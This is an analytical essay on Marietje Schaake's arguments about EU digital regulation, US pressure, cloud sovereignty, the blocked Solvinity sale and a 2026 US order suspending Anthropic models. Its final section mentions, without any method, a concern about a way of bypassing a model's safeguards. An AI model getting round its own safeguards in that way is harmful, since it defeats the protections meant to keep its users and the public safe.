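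Schaake told Radsch on the Brookings podcast that the law "doesn't say, what can and cannot be said" and only stops the spread of speech that is already illegal. That describes the first set of duties well. But she also said that platforms must act if disinformation has a substantial effect on public health or if foreign interference threatens democracy. Her disinformation example shows that the duty on systemic risk also covers lawful speech, because much disinformation is legal.

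Critics' best argument is that the law encourages companies to remove lawful posts. The Commission can fine a company heavily for failing to reduce a risk that the law defines only loosely, while a company will rarely suffer for taking down too much. A cautious company will therefore remove lawful posts without any official having to ask. The Judiciary Committee's Republicans add that platforms prefer one set of rules worldwide, so Americans lose posts as well. Breton's letter, sent hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on X, gave the critics their most vivid example. The Commission said afterwards that he had not cleared the timing or wording with its president.

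The Commission calls the charge "complete nonsense". A spokesperson said that 35% of the removals users had contested on TikTok and Meta's platforms were reversed (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Officials Warn of Trade Fallout Over Trump’s Tech Tariff Threat*). The figure shows that the right of appeal works and that platforms often take down posts they should have left alone, though mostly under their own rules rather than the law.

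The fine on X is better evidence for the Commission. The Commission fined X for a misleading blue verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches involved failing to remove a post. The Commission was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and disinformation, and a decision on that would show much more about how far the systemic-risk duty goes.

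Schaake also said that the US government itself interferes with speech, citing students detained over a critical op-ed and pressure on television networks to drop talk-show hosts. She said it does this "through pressure and intimidation", while Europe uses published laws that people can challenge. Another example is from November 2024, when Brendan Carr was a member of the Federal Communications Commission. Shortly before Trump chose him to lead it, Carr threatened Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple with losing their legal protection over what users post. Velliet thinks the threat succeeded in moving their moderation policies towards the administration's views. This damages the administration's credibility as a defender of free speech, but its hypocrisy does not make vague duties in European law any clearer.

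### What the fines amount to

Citing a New York Times column by Julia Angwin, Hari Sreenivasan told Schaake on PBS that the EU had fined Google $8.6 billion over a decade and Meta about $830 million in a recent case, and that Apple owed $13.5 billion in tax in Ireland. He asked whether it wasn't natural for the companies to ask Trump for help. Schaake replied that such fines were "just part of the cost of doing business" and questioned whether they were sufficient. She added that competition law is a century old, exists in the US too, and applies to European companies as well.

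The figures support her argument. Google's parent company earned about $100 billion in 2024, so ten years of EU fines came to roughly one month's profit. Meta's fine was worth about five days of its profit that year. Apple's bill was much larger but wasn't a fine, because the Commission had ordered Ireland to collect tax that it should never have waived. But €120 million was a serious sum for X, though not for Musk, because the company's yearly revenue was below $3 billion by most estimates.

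Velliet's account of the costs suggests why companies fight fines so hard even if the fines are cheap. The DMA and the GDPR oblige companies to change how they collect data and how they favour their own services, which threatens the way they make money every year. The order that comes with a one-time fine can be permanent. Schaake's phrase therefore describes the fines well but understates the effect of the laws.

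### Why the DSA draws more fire than the AI Act

In October 2025 Schaake found it striking that she heard much less American criticism of the AI Act than of the European law covering social networks. She argued that social networks are "the vehicle to influence populations", so a government that wants to affect elections and public debate in Europe cares most about that law. She acknowledged that American criticism of the AI Act might increase later.

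Velliet counted posts on X by American officials and members of Congress and found that more than 60% of those criticising EU digital rules since January 2025 mentioned censorship or free speech. This supports Schaake's point about their emphasis on speech, but it doesn't show that they want to influence European elections. Complaining about censorship also wins conservative votes at home, which Velliet considers one of the campaign's purposes. The emphasis may also reflect the timing of enforcement, since the Commission was already investigating X under the DSA, whereas its power to fine developers of general-purpose AI didn't begin until August 2026.

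Velliet found that Meta and X strongly oppose the DSA, while most other American technology firms worry more about the DMA, the GDPR and the AI Act, which cost them more. The administration has not put those laws first, as it would have if it were simply acting for the industry. On the DSA it seems to be pursuing its own political goals, with Musk and Zuckerberg as willing allies.

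## What she says Europe should do

Schaake wants Europe to enforce its laws, spend public money on European technology, build more of that technology and be ready to retaliate if Washington interferes. The Commission could enforce the law immediately with its current staff, but replacing American cloud companies would take many years and a great deal of money.

### Enforcing the law under pressure

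Schaake told Radsch in October 2025 that EU tech law "simply needs to be enforced no matter who is pushing back". She argued that laws lose their credibility and legitimacy once enforcement looks negotiable. She was already worried because, by her account, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had urged the commissioner responsible for competition not to talk about a competition case against Google.

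Meyers (2025), in *Can European tech regulation survive Trump 2.0?*, described similar suspicions. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. The fines were much lower than in past competition cases and came after unexplained delays. To lessen their impact, the Commission also exempted Facebook Marketplace from the DMA and dropped a second investigation of Apple. Both cases had started before Trump's re-election, so the Commission could hardly abandon them without embarrassment. It faced a harder test that September, when it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. The EU's trade commissioner held up the decision for several days during tariff talks, but the Commission went ahead, and it fined X three months later. American pressure seems to have delayed and weakened enforcement but not stopped it.

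Schaake told Radsch that competition authorities are independent. That is broadly true of national ones, but at EU level the Commission decides the big cases and also negotiates trade with Washington. Her story about von der Leyen illustrates the problem. Meyers proposes a separate authority to enforce EU digital law, which would make it harder to trade a fine for a lower tariff but would need new legislation. Until such an authority exists, Schaake's demand depends on a Commission whose resolve she doubts.

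### The dispute with Draghi

The Commission was meanwhile preparing to loosen some of the rules. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had reported to it on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He attributed much of the productivity gap with the United States to Europe's weak technology sector, and his many recommendations included simpler regulation.

Schaake and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, attacked this agenda in *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (Social Europe, 2025). They argued that deregulation would help the dominant companies more than start-ups, and that a single-minded pursuit of competitiveness would leave policy open to lobbying. They worried more that Washington could coerce Europe by restricting its access to advanced chips, or by making access to cloud computing depend on lenient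 treatment of American firms. They wrote that strict enforcement of the DMA would make room for European challengers, so Europe "doesn't have to choose" between competing and protecting itself.

That is hard to reconcile with her admission to Farsight earlier that year that Europe "will pay a price" for its rules. The admission is more believable, because although a rule that opens Apple's app store can help a European rival, a hospital that gives up the cheapest cloud provider for a European one pays more.

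The article is also unfair to Draghi, who made reducing dependence one of his three priorities. His real disagreement with Schaake is about cloud computing. He thought it was too late for Europe to build full-scale challengers to the big American providers, but wanted it to keep a competitive industry for sensitive data.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months and making it easier to train AI on personal data. Schaake and von Thun had already opposed such "simplification". But by her standard, the proposal is less troubling than quietly leaving the law unenforced, because the Parliament and national governments have to vote on it in public and can later reverse it.

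### Why she distrusts American "sovereign" clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded to European worries by selling "sovereign" cloud services, promising that data will stay in Europe and that customers will control operations. In her Financial Times column *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, Schaake (2026) dismissed these offers. She cited the cybersecurity expert Fleur van Leusden, who likens them to vegan chicken breast, on the grounds that technology is either sovereign or foreign.

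Her main legal argument concerns the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law under which American authorities can order a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. A data centre in Frankfurt therefore offers no protection if the company running it is under US jurisdiction. Schaake accurately describes a power to "force US companies to hand over data around the world" but leaves out the safeguards. Prosecutors generally need a judge to approve a warrant in a criminal investigation before they can read someone's stored messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, her other example, has weaker safeguards. Under its best-known section, a court approves the general procedures once a year rather than each target, and the targets must be foreigners abroad, a group that includes nearly all Europeans.

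The other danger is that an American company stops providing the service. Schaake cited Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to digital services and financial accounts after Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is disputed who disconnected him, but not that he lost his account because of American sanctions. Schaake didn't name Microsoft, and her wording is consistent with both versions.

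The example gives weaker support to her case for buying European technology. Khan moved his email to a Swiss provider, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. But the bank accounts he lost were in Britain. Banks outside the United States also obey American sanctions because they need access to the dollar, and switching to European software would not change that.

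### The sale of Solvinity

Schaake gives a Dutch example that combines both dangers. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl, formerly part of IBM, announced it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, for roughly €100 million. Solvinity runs the infrastructure behind DigiD, the login that Dutch citizens use for tax, pensions and health care. Schaake wrote that a takeover could "instantly alter the sovereign status of critical infrastructure".

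She described Solvinity as the host of citizens' identity, which makes its access to the data sound wider than it is. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the government agency Logius manages DigiD, and Solvinity "in principle" can't see the personal data in the account database, such as citizens' service numbers. It does receive users' IP and email addresses. The servers are in a secure government data centre, and Kyndryl promised to keep the data in the Netherlands.

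After a sale, an American court could have ordered Kyndryl to produce whatever it was able to obtain from its Dutch subsidiary. That would probably have included the addresses. Access to the database would have depended on what Solvinity could technically reach. If Logius encrypts the data and keeps the keys, the host can hand over only scrambled text, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require the host to be able to decrypt it. But a login system has to process some data in readable form at each login, and whoever administers the servers may be able to read it then, unless special hardware prevents this.

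Schaake accepts that some designs can keep everyone out, but says organisations typically use them only in highly sensitive settings. She mentions "air-gapped" storage, which is cut off from other networks and so wouldn't work for a service that millions of people use online. Customer-held keys are more practical, and she underrates them as a protection against snooping. But they don't protect against a shutdown. If sanctions forbade Kyndryl to serve the Dutch state, the system would stop running even though Logius held the keys.

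The Dutch competition authority (ACM) cleared the purchase in February 2026 because the two companies' combined market share was only about 15%. It said the public's concerns were unrelated to competition. The Investment Screening Bureau, which examines threats to national security, then advised against the deal. According to Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026), Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, blocked it under telecommunications law on 25 May. Aerdts belongs to D66, Schaake's old party. CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case* describes the decision as the bureau's first rejection of an American buyer.

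In July a Rotterdam court refused to suspend the ban. According to Hart van Nederland's *Rechtbank laat verbod op overname DigiD-beheerder in stand* (2026), it found that Solvinity could wait for the outcome of its objection without irreversible harm. The court therefore did not rule on the risk itself. Kyndryl accepted defeat and wrote about the deal in the past tense in its quarterly report, according to Techzine's *Kyndryl abandons Solvinity acquisition, but case not yet closed*. Solvinity's owners, who stood to make a lot of money, kept fighting. On 3 December Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) reported that they had appealed.

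The outcome shows that a takeover can't "instantly" change the status of critical infrastructure where a government can review the deal and is willing to block it. The ban also vindicates her alarm, since officials with access to the confidential file judged the risk serious enough to justify it. The ministry won't discuss its reasoning, citing national security and business secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether the CLOUD Act or the fear of a shutdown decided the case. Schaake wants public authorities to answer for their decisions, and that secrecy makes this one difficult to examine.

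### Buying European

Banning a sale does not change existing contracts with American companies. Schaake told Radsch that European taxpayers are "feeding the monster that's attacking them." She wants governments to set new conditions for future contracts and criteria for cancelling current ones. Governments are among the technology companies' largest customers, so they could also demand transparency about automated decisions.

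CSIS reports that France's domestic intelligence agency ended a decade-long contract with Palantir, and that Germany also turned to European providers such as ChapsVision. Switching is harder for most offices. Schaake herself says outsourcing drives out the staff who understand the systems, and an agency needs those people to move its data elsewhere. Breaking a contract early can also mean paying compensation. ACM's more modest suggestion was that Dutch public bodies negotiate and buy jointly.

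The EU's main attempt to use procurement in this way is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. Before buying cloud services for critical public functions, governments would have to assess the risks and then choose a provider that meets one of four levels of assurance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. European providers had about 29% of the European cloud market in 2017, according to Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), and about 15% by 2025, according to the market analysts at Synergy Research.

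Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out the levels. The lowest requires only that the infrastructure be in the EU. The next requires a provider to demonstrate independence from non-EU countries. The third adds European ownership, control and staff, and the highest requires control of the entire supply chain. Schaake had hoped the act would clarify which providers "truly answer to European law", but a provider can meet the lowest level through data location alone, which she considers no protection at all. Still, levels are more workable than her choice between sovereign and foreign, because a town's swimming-pool bookings don't need the same protection as its population register.

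Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presented the position of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for large technology companies. The defence industry also worries about excluding American suppliers, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the act to preserve the status quo. They point out that it treats dependence as an information-security risk, and that its legal test, whether a service helps preserve "public order", leaves out public activities that a broader policy would cover.

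The narrow test probably has a legal purpose. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised American bidders access to many public contracts. The agreement allows exceptions for security and public order, but not for a general preference for European firms. Schaake's wider programme would therefore require the EU to change or break that promise. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) shows that the act was still going through the Parliament and Council on 18 November 2026, so it did not yet apply to any contracts.

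### Building a Eurostack

Governments can favour European suppliers in procurement only where such suppliers exist. The Eurostack is meant to create them, in areas from chips and cloud computing to everyday software. Schaake described it to Farsight as a public set of systems for basic functions such as payments, health care and government, which private companies would build under public rules. "I'm a liberal myself," she said, agreeing that companies are better than governments at developing such systems.

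A 2025 study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group with large technology companies among its backers, put it at more than €5 trillion. Both organizations had an interest in the result, and their estimates seem to cover different things. The lower sum would help European alternatives get started, while the higher one is closer to the price of fully replacing American technology. Even €300 billion would be a modest budget for developing frontier AI. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 alone, about a third of that ten-year sum, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

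Schaake called for "much more dramatic investments" on the podcast but named no sum. Radsch asked her where on this list Europe should begin. She didn't choose, and said she would judge the effort only once Europe had tried. She took encouragement from Ukraine, which became a leading maker of drones because it had to. Ukraine is a shaky precedent for independence, though, because its drones rely heavily on Chinese parts.

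She is more specific about capital. She told Farsight that Europe loses talented people to the United States "because that's where the capital is", and complained that the EU had been talking about a capital union for 20 years. A start-up seeking investors across Europe faces 27 sets of insolvency, tax and company law, and European households keep much of their savings in bank deposits. Common rules and a stronger EU supervisor would make it easier for pension funds and other investors to back growing companies in other EU countries. Draghi recommended much the same, so this is the least controversial part of her programme in principle. It has stalled because governments don't want to give up their own supervisors and tax rules. It would also work slowly, and investors could still put the extra money into American companies.

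### Being ready to retaliate

Early in 2025, Schaake was cautious about countermeasures. She told Farsight that it was hard to discuss retaliation before anyone knew what Europe would be retaliating against. She said that having the means to retaliate was "a strong signal to send" and that Europe couldn't "just take it lying down", but that nobody wanted a trade war.

The tools she discussed included the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which the EU adopted in 2023. The Commission first examines whether a foreign government is using economic pressure to change EU policy. A qualified majority of member states, at least 15 countries with 65% of the population, must then agree that it is. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, exclude companies from public contracts or restrict services, investment and intellectual property. No single government has a veto, but a group of nervous exporting countries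 can block these measures.

By September she had gone further, signing an open letter to von der Leyen. AlgorithmWatch's *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats* (2025) reproduces the letter and lists her among the individual signatories as author of *The Tech Coup*. The signatories wanted the Commission to explore retaliating against American technology companies under the instrument and using export controls to limit American access to critical European technologies. Later they wrote that the time had come to put such measures "into effect". They argued that concessions, including that summer's trade deal, had only encouraged Washington to ask for more.

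Signing a joint letter doesn't commit her to every line. Her change of position is also understandable, since by then Trump had imposed tariffs and was threatening more over digital rules. But the letter gives no account of what would happen next. Europe's greatest source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, but those machines contain American components. Restrictions on American cloud services would hurt the European hospitals and companies that use them. Europe has reason to build alternatives first, because they would make the threat more credible.

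Washington's behaviour gives the signatories' argument some support. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Emmanuel Macron called for the use of the instrument, and Trump dropped the threat within days. But markets had fallen and NATO had offered talks, so it's impossible to say how much the European threat contributed.

### When Washington switched off the models

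In June 2026 Europe suddenly lost access to American technology. On the 12th the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that it disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

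European users lost access for only about two and a half weeks, and American users lost it too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose them, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

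European politicians from several parties called it a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the label. He argues that the government apparently wanted the models offline for everybody, and that the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool quickly available. He is persuasive about the motive, but Schaake's argument depends less on the motive than on the government's ability to cut off access. Christakis accepts that one government withdrew a technology from the whole world at short notice.

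When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Schaake concluded that the American giants were no longer the only ones able to build such systems, and that this opened "a lot of opportunities for European entrepreneurs". She was right that the technology would spread. By mid-2026 open models were only months behind the best American ones, and European companies could build products on them. But many of the cheap alternatives to American models were Chinese, so European buyers who switched to them would depend on China instead of the United States. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of under $6 million also covered only the final training run, not the research and chips behind it. Computing power was still so scarce in 2026 that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent it from a competitor.

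AI Frontiers therefore recommends working with American companies while building European ones. Europe would offer the American companies data centres and electricity, so that Washington would hurt its own industry by cutting Europe off. The June order suggests that this might not stop Washington, because the government issued it despite the damage to an American company with hundreds of millions of users, though that damage may help explain why the ban was so short. Refusing American models altogether would be worse, at least for now. Christakis points out that banks and hospitals need the strongest models to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and the EU had already waited about two months longer than the first American organisations for access to Anthropic's Mythos.
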